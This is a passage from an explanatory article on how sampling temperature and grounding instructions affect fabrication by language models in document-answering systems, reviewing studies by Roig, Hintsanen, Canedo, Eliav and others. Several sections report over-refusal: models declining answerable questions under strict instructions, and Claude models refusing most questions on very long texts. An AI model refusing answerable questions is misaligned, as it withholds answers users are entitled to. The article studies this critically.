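Anthropic has also restricted the setting. In October 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. The evidence for later models is second-hand. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer reported that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request contains a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the three settings, and OpenRouter, which resells access to models, ignores them in requests. A request that fails at one service may therefore go through at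 another without the chosen temperature. Anthropic has since released a 5.5 generation of Sonnet, Opus and Haiku, and developers should check each model before relying on the setting.

OpenAI advises that a temperature of 0 is best for truthful question answering, but this advice is useful only if the chosen model accepts the setting. Running an open model on one's own server is more dependable, because the developer controls the decoding software and can use greedy decoding regardless of what hosted services allow.

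A developer can test whether temperature 0 works on a hosted model by asking for something with many equally good answers, such as a name for a fictional town, and sending the request twenty times with the lowest thinking level available. An error means the model rejects the setting. If most of the names are the same, with perhaps one or two alternatives from near-ties, the server is probably using greedy decoding. If the model returns many different names, the server is almost certainly sampling. The test also needs a run at the default temperature, because a model that strongly favors one name would repeat it under either setting.

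## Measured effects of temperature on fabrication

At zero temperature, a model stops giving some wrong answers but gives others consistently, so the net effect on a real system has to be measured. Few researchers have counted fabricated answers at several temperatures. The largest such experiment is Roig's, which uses a database of fictional facts so that a program can score fabrications without human judgment.

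### How Roig tested temperature

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to models with several hundred billion. Each model answered questions about generated documents included in its prompt. All 35 models took the test with 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 English words), but only 26 took it with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000, because many models do not support such long prompts.

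Every model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. Answers vary from run to run at temperatures above zero, so a single run could not separate the effect of temperature from chance. The experiment took 4,264 runs and about 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them document text.

The fabrication rate covers both questions about non-existent entities and questions about details that a particular document omits. A model could supply an omitted detail by copying it from a neighboring document, and Roig counts this mix-up as fabrication too.

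Nearly all the published rates at 32,000 tokens are multiples of 1/1,008, which would fit 126 questions asked eight times each. If so, each question accounts for 0.8 percentage points, and two or three questions can produce a two-point difference between temperatures.

### Fabrication rates by model and prompt length

Roig reports each model's best case, the lowest fabrication rate it reached at any temperature on any server tested. A developer who has not tested every setting should expect a higher rate. The medians below are calculated from the published rates.

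| Prompt size | Models tested | Lowest rate | Median rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 26% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 30% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 41% | 0 |

Even with a fairly short prompt and the most favorable temperature, the median model invented an answer to about one unanswerable question in four.

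The rows cover different sets of models, which makes the bottom row look somewhat worse than it should. Seven models stayed below 10% at 32,000 tokens, but only two of them, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next, were tested at 200,000. Both had a rate of 7.04% on the short prompt. On the longest one, Qwen3 Next rose to 10.25% and GLM 4.6 to 69.53%, so a low rate on short documents is weak evidence of a low rate on long ones.

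When prompts grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the best-case fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 40% to 32%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%. Both would fall if a model gave fewer usable answers of any kind.

### Finding facts and resisting invention

Roig also measured how accurately each model answered questions whose answer was in a single document. High accuracy on these questions often did not come with a low rate of fabrication on unanswerable ones. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly but fabricated answers to 50% of the unanswerable ones. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the answerable questions correctly and fabricated answers to only 3% of the unanswerable ones.

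These two models would rank equally on a test with only answerable questions. If one question in ten had no answer in the documents, the Llama model would fabricate answers to about 5% of all questions and the GLM model to about 0.3%.

GLM 4.5, the best model in the test, answered 98% of the answerable questions correctly, so it did not get its low fabrication rate by declining nearly everything.

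Roig attributes resistance to fabrication mainly to training, because models from the same developer tend to have similar fabrication rates whatever their size. The evidence is mixed. Three GLM models stayed at or below 7% on the short prompt, but GLM 4.7 reached 16%. The rates for the Llama 3.1 models were 40% (8 billion parameters), 50% (70 billion) and 27% (405 billion). Even the largest did far worse than much smaller models from other developers.

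Roig (2026) also found the gap between the two abilities in an earlier test of 33 models, reported in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. That test used the same method, so it supports the finding but is not an independent check.

### Whether a higher temperature reduces fabrication

Roig compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, prompt size and hardware. The lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature above zero in 48 combinations (53%) and at zero in the other 42 (47%). Roig concludes that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination "for the majority of models".

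The count does not support that conclusion, because it compares temperature zero with the best of three other settings. Zero came first in 42 of the 90 combinations. If temperature made no difference and each setting were equally likely to come first, zero would do so in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23.

Those 42 wins also do not prove that zero is better. At the three higher temperatures, the eight runs differ, so lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. At zero, the runs are nearly identical, and the model gets almost every question either right every time or wrong every time. The average at zero can therefore land further from the other three, in either direction, even if temperature has no average effect across many sets of questions.

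A setting whose results vary more will come both first and last more often. In the extreme case, where the other three settings always tie, zero temperature would win half the combinations by chance. The chance level is therefore between 25% and 50%, a range that includes the 47% result. Counting how often zero temperature came last would help distinguish a real advantage, which would make last places rare, from chance.

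The 90 combinations are also not independent. The same model can appear at three prompt sizes and on two or three kinds of hardware, so a quirk of that model affects all its entries.

The size of the differences is more informative than how often each temperature had the lower rate. On Nvidia servers at 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 6.35% at zero temperature to 8.43% at a higher temperature. On AMD servers at 128,000 tokens, it rose from 7.71% at zero to 9.79% at T = 1. Both increases were about two percentage points.

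On the AMD servers at 32,000 tokens, however, the same model had a rate of 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects that an older version of vLLM, the program that ran the models, was responsible. The gap between the two sets of servers was about four times as large as the effect of temperature. At zero temperature, another model, Qwen3 235B-A22B, fabricated 24.01% of the time on one Nvidia server and 21.63% on another of the same type.

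The published tables also show how much a developer could reduce fabrication by tuning the temperature. One table gives each model's fabrication rate at the temperature with the best overall accuracy, and another gives its lowest rate at any temperature tested. At 32,000 tokens, the two rates differ by less than one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models. The median difference is 0.2 points, and the largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B.

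### Looping at zero temperature

The clearest effect of temperature in Roig's data was on looping, in which a model repeats itself until the software cuts it off. Almost no model looped with prompts of 32,000 tokens. With longer prompts, nearly every affected model looped most often at T = 0 and least often at T = 1, as in these four cases.

| Model and prompt size | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
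|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Models tend to continue patterns in their text, so once a passage has appeared two or three times, another copy becomes likely. Suppose that after each copy the probability of one more is 0.9. With random sampling at T = 1, the chance of 50 more copies in a row is about 0.5%, because the loop can end after any copy. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so it repeats the passage indefinitely. Roig suggests that long prompts make the problem worse by giving such patterns more opportunities to form.

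GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at zero temperature as at T = 1, partly because it almost never looped at T = 1. The difference is about 2.5 answers per hundred. At 128,000 tokens and zero temperature, it looped in only 0.29% of answers, but Roig calculates that this would mean about 640 failed questions a month for 1,000 users asking ten questions a day, compared with none at T = 1.

A looped answer does less harm than a fabricated one because anyone can see that it has failed, and software can detect it by its length. Retrying the request at zero temperature will probably produce the same loop, so a retry should use a higher temperature. Roig also proposes testing a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The penalty might stop loops under greedy decoding, but it could also make a model less likely to repeat a correct figure when it has to write it twice.

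Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 for reliability. The looping results are a good reason to consider these temperatures for long documents, but the fabrication results give little reason to choose or avoid them.

### How far Roig's results can be trusted

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells enterprise AI software, and Signal65 supplied the computers. Neither company has an obvious interest in favoring one temperature over another. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different method. This matters more than the company ties because every result depends on one set of document templates and one scoring program.

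The test also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it used only English. The experiments date from around the end of 2025, and developers have since released newer versions of several of the model families, so the individual rates are a poor guide to current models. The finding that temperature has a small effect will probably hold up better. Other experiments at temperatures between 0 and 1 also found small effects, although most of them did not measure fabrication.

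### Experiments that found little change

In an early experiment, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on a 100-question multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to medicine. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature, and GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question version. Accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount between temperatures 0 and 1 for any of the nine models.

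The result is limited evidence about fabrication because multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, so the model does not have to invent one. An exam with only 100 questions could also easily miss an effect of two or three points.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, made a tighter comparison with newer models. They asked 1,094 questions about little-known details on which published sources disagree, and the models had to answer from memory. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. An answer to this question counts as complete recall only if it contains both dates and no incorrect date.

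Pan and colleagues had four open-weight models answer every question at T = 0 and again at T = 1, with all other settings fixed. Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points, or five questions. A paired test, which compares only the questions where the two settings gave different outcomes, found no significant change for any model.

They also report the share of answers that failed because they included a wrong account or contained none of the right ones. At zero temperature, this share was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower for three models and 0.9 points higher for the fourth. "I don't know" and an invented date both count as failures, so the share would not change if zero temperature replaced abstentions with inventions.

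A third experiment is closer to a retrieval system because the models received supporting passages with the questions. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of health questions at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Software broke each answer into simple statements linking two things, then scored their similarity to the passage and to a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

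For three of the four models, most scores moved by no more than 0.02 across the four temperatures. Falcon-7B, the weakest model, changed more. On one set of questions, the similarity of its answers to the reference answers dropped from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1. These scores are averages over whole answers, so a summary with one invented dosage could still score well.

*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on questions about images, a 3-billion-parameter model hallucinated at a rate of 34% with greedy decoding and 35% with one method of random sampling.

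### How the choice of questions shapes the result

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found a large effect in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They asked five models factual questions without supplying documents, and collected ten answers per question at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily for every model as temperature rose, and small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

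However, Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model had already answered correctly at zero temperature, 1,000 for each model and dataset, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The test left out every question that the model got wrong at zero, where random sampling might have produced the right answer. This selection suits their purpose of measuring how stable a model's correct answers are, but the results cannot show whether zero temperature reduces wrong answers across all the questions a system receives.

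*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines questions to which a Mistral model and a Qwen model gave confident wrong answers. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82% to 86% of repeated samples contained the same wrong answer. At 0.7, the share fell to 68% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, but the correct answer appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At 1.0, the models repeated the error less often, but their text became incoherent rather than correct. Raising the temperature therefore rarely corrects a confident wrong answer.

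Keeping only some of the questions can strongly change the measured effect of temperature. In one version of the earlier worked example, the model's top choice is right on 40 questions (type A) and wrong on 60 (type B). Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% on type A alone and raises it from 0% to 35% on type B alone. On the full test, accuracy only rises from 40% to 41%.

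### Temperature range and model size

Fastowski and colleagues present their result as contrary to Renze and Guven's, but the two experiments also covered different temperature ranges. When Renze and Guven raised GPT-3.5's temperature above 1, the model's accuracy dropped quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text no longer made sense.

The temperature formula explains the collapse. A token that is 1% as probable as the top token at T = 1 becomes 10% as probable at T = 2. A vocabulary contains many thousands of unsuitable tokens, and their combined probability can then exceed that of the few sensible ones. Few question-answering systems run at such temperatures, so a steep fall between 1 and 2 is not a reason to choose 0 over 0.7.

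Small models are also more sensitive to temperature. Li and colleagues tested 12 open models on six abilities at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. In summarization, the ability closest to answering from a document, the largest relative variation in score was 154% for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, 89% for those with 6 to 13 billion, and 4% for those with 40 to 80 billion. They did not measure fabrication, and they scored each summary by comparing its wording with an expert's version. Still, a test will tend to show a strong effect if it uses small models at temperatures up to 2, and almost none if it uses large models at temperatures up to 1.

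### Averages and single answers

Renze and Guven found that GPT-3.5's average accuracy across all problems stayed similar as temperature changed, but its accuracy on individual problems varied significantly in two of their ten subject exams. At zero temperature the model tended to get a problem right in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures its results were more mixed.

In the worked example, if about 52% of the questions were type A, a study that compared only averages would show no effect of temperature. An employee who asked a type B question would still get the wrong answer every time at zero temperature, and slightly less than half the time at T = 1.

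### Temperature beside model choice and prompt length

The figures below use Roig's tables to compare temperature with two other developer decisions. They are differences in fabrication rate, in percentage points, calculated from each model's published rates.

| Change | Typical difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another model, at 32,000 tokens | 26 | 77 |
| Going from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens | 10 | 62 |
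| Tuning temperature for low fabrication instead of overall accuracy, at 32,000 tokens | 0.2 | 3.5 |

For model choice, the typical difference is the gap between the models a quarter and three quarters of the way down the ranking. For the other two rows, it is the median difference. The temperature row compares two well-chosen settings, so the gap between a model's best and worst temperatures would be larger. For overall accuracy, that gap was about 2 points for the median model at 32,000 tokens and 8.8 points at most.

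Even with a generous allowance for this, temperature matters much less than the choice of model or the length of the prompt. Replacing the median model with any of the best seven would cut fabrication on unanswerable questions from 26% to about 7% or less. Shortening the prompt, for instance by retrieving five relevant pages instead of a whole archive, is also likely to help most models more than any temperature setting.

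A developer who still wants to tune the temperature needs a large test. The two rates in the DeepSeek example were 6.4% and 8.4%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 2,500 different unanswerable questions at each setting, according to the standard sample-size formula. Reusing the same questions at both settings reduces that number, but the result of a fifty-question test would still be mostly due to chance.

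## What an instruction to answer only from supplied material does

A grounding instruction is part of the text from which the model computes each token's score, so it can change which token ranks first. Temperature acts on the scores afterward and leaves the top-ranked token the same.

### How the instruction changes the scores

Suppose the staff assistant receives the handbook page, the question about carrying over leave, and the instruction "Answer only from the handbook, and if the answer is not there, say so". The instruction tends to raise the scores of words that appear on the page and of words that begin an abstention. It doesn't remove any token from the vocabulary, so the model can still answer "five days", and the patterns from training that made that answer likely are still in the model.

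*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) tests the effect of such instructions with pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. Both prompts in a pair might state that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital. The expected answer is London if the instruction is to use only the context, and Paris if it is to use prior knowledge. A model that can give either answer on request still has both sources of information, and the instruction changes how much each one affects the answer.

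Suppose the instruction adds 1.5 to the score of the token that begins an abstention. Under the temperature formula, this multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 4.5 at T = 1. The table shows how often the assistant would abstain on four questions if each had only one other possible reply. The figures are invented.

| Question | T = 1, without instruction | T = 1, with | Zero temperature, without | Zero temperature, with |
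|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the page, weak guess | 30% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Not on the page, strong guess | 10% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer needs two pages combined | 25% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Answer stated on the page | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

At zero temperature, the instruction either makes the assistant refuse instead of answering or has no effect. It stops the weak guess but not the strong one. It also makes the assistant refuse the third question, which it would otherwise have answered correctly. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues, the answer token scored 3.25 higher than the abstention token, so an instruction would have to close that gap to prevent the answer.

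An instruction to answer only from supplied material changes some scores more than others. Ideally, it makes the model abstain much more often when the material has no answer and only slightly more often when it does. How well a model makes that distinction depends on its training.

### Why some models obey more than others

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three OpenAI models 100 questions, left the space for supporting text blank, and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

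Developers can train a model to rely on supplied text. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) describes training tasks in which the text contradicts common sense, so a model that answers from its stored knowledge will be wrong.

Models often follow a supplied passage with little instruction to do so. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to carry out requests. When the prompt contained a false fact in a few bare words, the tuned models followed it less often than the untuned ones and more often gave neither the false answer nor the remembered one. Both versions followed the same kind of falsehood 88% to 100% of the time when it came in a coherent passage.

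If a well-written passage already determines most of a model's answers, a grounding instruction adds little when the passage contains the answer and should matter most when it doesn't.

### Supplying the text and restricting the model to it

Developers usually add documents and a grounding instruction at the same time, so it is easy to credit the instruction with an improvement that came from the documents. When Freeman and colleagues added structured equipment data to a prompt, a judge preferred the result to the original in all 100 trials. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the trials repeated one task and the judge was the same model that had written the answers. The test also does not isolate the effect of an instruction, because it changed the data in the prompt.

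*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) varied the two separately. The facts came from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements that link two things, such as a city and its country. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions at temperature 0. The strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts", and the permissive prompt told them to use their own knowledge as well. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

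| Facts in the prompt | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Correct facts | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Facts about something else | 0.231 | 0.005 |

Comparing the scores within a column shows the effect of the facts, which is large under either prompt. With no facts, or with the wrong ones, the strict prompt removed nearly all the correct answers that the models could give from memory. A reworded strict prompt had much the same effect, with a score of 0.019 without facts. These models therefore followed the restriction closely. However, F1 doesn't distinguish an abstention from a wrong answer, so the scores don't show how many fabrications the instruction prevented.

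Canedo warns against reading the middle row as evidence that the instruction makes answers slightly worse when the facts are correct. The strict prompt also required a fixed layout with a list of evidence, while the permissive prompt allowed free text. Changing how the scoring program extracted answers reversed which prompt scored higher.

Canedo also retracts an earlier finding. He had used the strict prompt when the models received facts and the permissive prompt when they received none, and facts seemed to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four steps. When he used the strict prompt in both conditions, facts improved answers to questions of one, two and three steps, and the four-step result was inconclusive. Comparisons between a retrieval system and a plain chatbot can mislead in the same way if only one of them has a grounding instruction.

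### Tests with and without the instruction

Hintsanen compared answers to the same 50 questions with and without an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient. Ten questions had an answer in the supplied text. The other 40 had missing, off-topic or contradictory evidence, or came with a demand for a confident answer that the evidence did not support. The over-refusal columns below are calculated from the published rates.

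| Model | Hallucination, without instruction | Hallucination, with | Over-refusals, without | Over-refusals, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Hintsanen counts any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. That includes answers to ten questions on which two sources disagreed. Repeating one source without mentioning the conflict is a fault, but it is not fabrication, because the answer is in the supplied material. GPT-4o-mini did this on all ten questions without the instruction. On the other 30 unanswerable questions, its errors fell from nine without the instruction to zero with it.

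That is a large effect, but zero errors in 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The over-refusal rate is even less certain, because it comes from one question each in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The three models are also old by current standards.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the 959 multiple-choice questions included "Insufficient information" as an option. Some prompts contained a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, such as the minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. Without a grounding instruction, these statements led the models to wrong answers on 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly with no supplied text.

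An instruction to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain roughly halved these errors, mostly by increasing abstentions. Accuracy dropped even when the prompt contained the correct passage, which is direct evidence that the instruction can prevent correct answers. The wrong answers in this test are misapplied facts, so the reduction in errors is indirect evidence about fabrication.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether a passage applied to the question, and the models detected only 62.4% of the mismatches. An instruction to ignore inapplicable text cannot help with a mismatch that the model fails to detect.

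### The price of a prevented fabrication

The balance between fabrication and over-refusal depends on what share of questions the documents leave unanswered. In GPT-4o-mini's results without the conflicting sources, the instruction prevents fabrication on 30% of unanswerable questions and causes refusal on 10% of answerable ones. If the staff assistant received 1,000 questions and the handbook had no answer to 100 of them, the instruction would prevent 30 fabrications and withhold 90 correct answers. The two numbers would be equal if a quarter of all questions had no answer.

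Preventing one fabrication may still be worth three unnecessary refusals, because an employee can take a refused question to the personnel office but may lose the leave by trusting an invented deadline. But the two rates behind this calculation come from samples of 30 and ten questions, so a developer needs to measure both on real questions, including plenty that the documents do answer.

### Comparing wordings

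In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, an early study, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared prompt wordings on the same passages. In one test, they replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one. Among responses that contained either the model's memorized answer or the false one, they measured the share that gave the memorized answer. A second test had 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, 50 of which the supplied documents did not answer.

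The shortest change added "based on the given text" to the question. A second put a general instruction before the passage. A third presented the passage as a statement by someone named Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table shows results for prompts without worked examples.

| Wording | GPT-3.5: memorized answer | GPT-3.5: correct abstention | Llama 2 7B: correct abstention |
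|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 30.6% | 14.3% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 65.3% | 16.3% |
| General instruction | 17.7% | 81.6% | 26.5% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 83.3% | 30.6% |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 87.8% | 36.7% |

Giving GPT-3.5 the option to abstain was not enough on its own. Every version of the news test offered "I don't know" as a choice, but the model chose it on only 30.6% of the unanswerable questions until the prompt tied the question to the text.

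Zhou and colleagues say the opinion wording works because it asks a question the model can't answer from memory. A model can answer "Who performed at the halftime show?" from memory, but it has no memory of what Bob thinks. "According to the handbook, how much leave can I carry over?" is a more natural way to attribute the answer to a source, and it probably works for the same reason.

The loss of accuracy on answerable questions depended on the model. GPT-3.5 answered all of them correctly under all five wordings. Llama 2 lost little accuracy in the versions above, but when the prompt included worked examples, the combined wording raised its correct abstentions from 69.4% to 91.8% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 56.5% to 43.5%. Both models are long out of date, so the ranking of the wordings is more useful than the percentages, and even the ranking needs retesting on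 a current model.

More forceful wording does not reliably work better. *Task Matters* (2025) tested three wordings on two small models: "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B performed about the same with all three, but OLMo-7B did much worse with the strongest.

Another common suggestion is to have the model quote its evidence before it answers, so that the quotation becomes part of the text from which it generates the answer. In 1,500 trials with an evidence-first prompt, Canedo found that the cited evidence became slightly more faithful to the supplied facts (+0.028) while answer accuracy fell slightly (−0.021). Although the order made little difference, quotations are still useful because a reader or a program can check whether they appear in the source.

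Telling a model to prioritize the passage can also do harm. *FutureBench* (2026) varied the prompt while keeping the passages fixed, and found that this instruction made models adopt more false answers when the passage was wrong. In systems that call tools, developers sometimes add a sentence specifying what the model should output when a lookup fails.

### Deduction from the supplied text

A strict instruction can forbid more than the developer intends. The employee with twelve years of service is entitled to 27 days, but the handbook page doesn't state that number, so the assistant has to work it out from the rule. If the instruction allows only what the page states, the assistant should refuse the question, even though the page fully determines the answer.

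Google Cloud warns in its prompting guide for Gemini 3 that instructions such as "do not infer" or "do not guess" may cause the model to fail at basic logic or arithmetic, or at combining information from different parts of a document. It recommends instead telling the model to perform calculations and deductions strictly from the provided text and to use no outside information.

The same guide also has a template for a "strictly grounded assistant", which tells the model not to assume or infer anything from the provided facts and to report them exactly as they appear. If the text does not explicitly state the exact answer, the model must say that the information is unavailable. The guide criticizes this blanket prohibition a few paragraphs earlier. The template may suit a system that extracts contract clauses, but it would make the staff assistant more likely to refuse to answer the twelve-year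 question. Google Cloud gives no measurements for either wording.

The prompt that Muhamed and colleagues used for one of their RefusalBench test sets avoids the conflict by forbidding external knowledge but explicitly permitting common-sense inference and basic mathematics on the supplied passages. It also lists the problems that justify a refusal, with a code for each, so a developer can easily count refusals of each kind and see which are too frequent.

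### Long prompts and competing rules

A grounding instruction is often one sentence among many in a system prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicts between an operator's instruction and another instruction, using 50 scenarios about tools and files. When the operator's instruction stood alone, gpt-oss followed it over the conflicting one in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model version and settings. When the instruction was surrounded by other realistic text in an operator prompt of about 200 words, the figure fell to between 46% and 70%. With the realistic prompts, models followed the later of the two conflicting instructions more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

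If grounding instructions behave the same way, a user who ends a question with "just give me your best guess" could override one at the top of the prompt. Hintsanen's small test suggests that this doesn't always happen. On ten unanswerable questions that came with a demand for a confident answer, GPT-4o-mini answered five without the grounding instruction and none with it. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 3 may drop prohibitions that appear too early in a complex prompt, and advises developers to put them at the end.

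*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how well models follow rules as the number of rules grows. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as word counts and forbidden words. The models followed every rule in 59% to 94% of responses when given ten rules, 9% to 31% when given 40, and 0% to 2% when given 80.

Models follow any single rule more often than these figures suggest. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 80 in less than 2% of responses. A grounding instruction in a crowded prompt may therefore still work most of the time. Its position in the prompt can matter, but the effect varies by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance in two models and reduced it in two others. No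 text format, such as plain text or a table, was best for every model.

Eliav's second experiment gave the same models an invented reference work of up to 512,000 tokens and asked for facts missing from it. The models fabricated no answers in 5,760 attempts. They ran at their default temperatures, so a very low fabrication rate does not require zero temperature. However, the attempts repeat at most 120 different questions in several formats, all about one fictional world, and Eliav acknowledges that a model that declined every question would also score zero.

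Some of the models often refused to answer. When a question contained a false figure and the text had the correct one, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused with the shortest text but refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% of the time at 512,000 tokens. At that length, with the text in markdown format, Sonnet 5 also failed a third of the plain factual questions. Three-quarters of those failures were refusals, so it refused about a quarter of the questions it could have answered from the text. Eliav did not run the same questions without a grounding instruction, so the refusals may come from training, the length of the text or the prompt. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

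### Combining the instruction with a low temperature

Two experiments varied both the instruction and the temperature. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each prompt was a plain question, a question with worked examples, or a question with an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. The choice of prompt significantly affected accuracy in all three models, and temperature had a comparatively small effect.

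The scores were very low, however, and even the best prompts, which included worked examples, had a mean F1 of only 0.1889. A correct answer can score about that low if it is long. A 40-word answer that contains five of the eight words in the reference has an F1 of 0.21. Worked examples may have raised the score partly by leading the models to write short answers. The "I don't know" prompt made answers closer in meaning to the references but less precise, which Kabakuş attributes to cautious refusals. The experiment apparently supplied no documents, so it compares general instructions and does not test grounding in a source.

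*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) studied a task in which facts should come only from the supplied text. GPT-4.1-nano rewrote 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements, and a program looked for invented content, such as software that did not exist when the person held the job. The full system had five defenses: rules in the prompt, a timeline of when each technology appeared, two automatic checks of the output, and a second model as reviewer. The table shows the average number of cases of invented content detected per résumé.

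| | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| All five defenses | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With all the defenses, the number of incidents across 25 résumés doubled from three at T = 0 to six at T = 1. If temperature had no effect, nine incidents would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. The figures without defenses are noisy too. At T = 0 their standard deviation was 3.84, larger than the average, because a few résumés contained many incidents.

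The test's design also explains part of the drop from the first row to the second. One defense searches for cloud services from a provider that the original job description did not mention, and restores the original text if it finds any. The detector then runs the same search, so it cannot find any. These cloud services accounted for 55 of the 62 incidents in the undefended résumés at T = 0. A separate detector counted technologies too new for the job. The defenses reduced those incidents from seven to one at T = 0 and from eight to four at T = 1.

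Indukuri and Agrawal also tested the prompt rules alone at T = 0, without the step that restores the original text. Detected incidents fell from 62 to zero. The comparison is fair because it uses the same task with and without the rules, but it covers only one model at one temperature. They conclude that such rules weaken as the temperature rises, but their evidence comes from the full system, where anachronisms increased from one to four.

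The program detected no incidents, but it could have missed inventions because it checked company names and job titles but not claims such as a 90% cut in response times. One prompt rule required only that metrics be "realistic for the time period", which an invented figure can satisfy. A rule that every number must appear in the original résumé would be stricter, and software could check it.

The averages move in the directions the temperature formula would suggest, since a low temperature favors the top choice and the instruction makes that choice more likely to be right. The data are too noisy to confirm this pattern, but it suggests first finding a wording that makes abstention the top choice on unanswerable questions without making the model abstain on too many answerable ones, and then lowering the temperature if the model still accepts that setting.

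## When retrieved text lacks the answer or gets it wrong

A grounding instruction tells the model to use the supplied text, but it has no effect on which text the search step supplies. Search software typically ranks pages by how closely they match the question and passes on the top few, even if none of them contains the answer. When an employee asks how many days of leave carry over into the next year, the staff assistant might receive any of these pages:

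- a page on how to book leave, which does not mention carrying it over
- a page that allows carrying leave over "up to the limit in the staff agreement", without the agreement itself
- a page that allows three days, although the model learned in training that the company allows five
- a page that allows 50 days, because someone mistyped "5"

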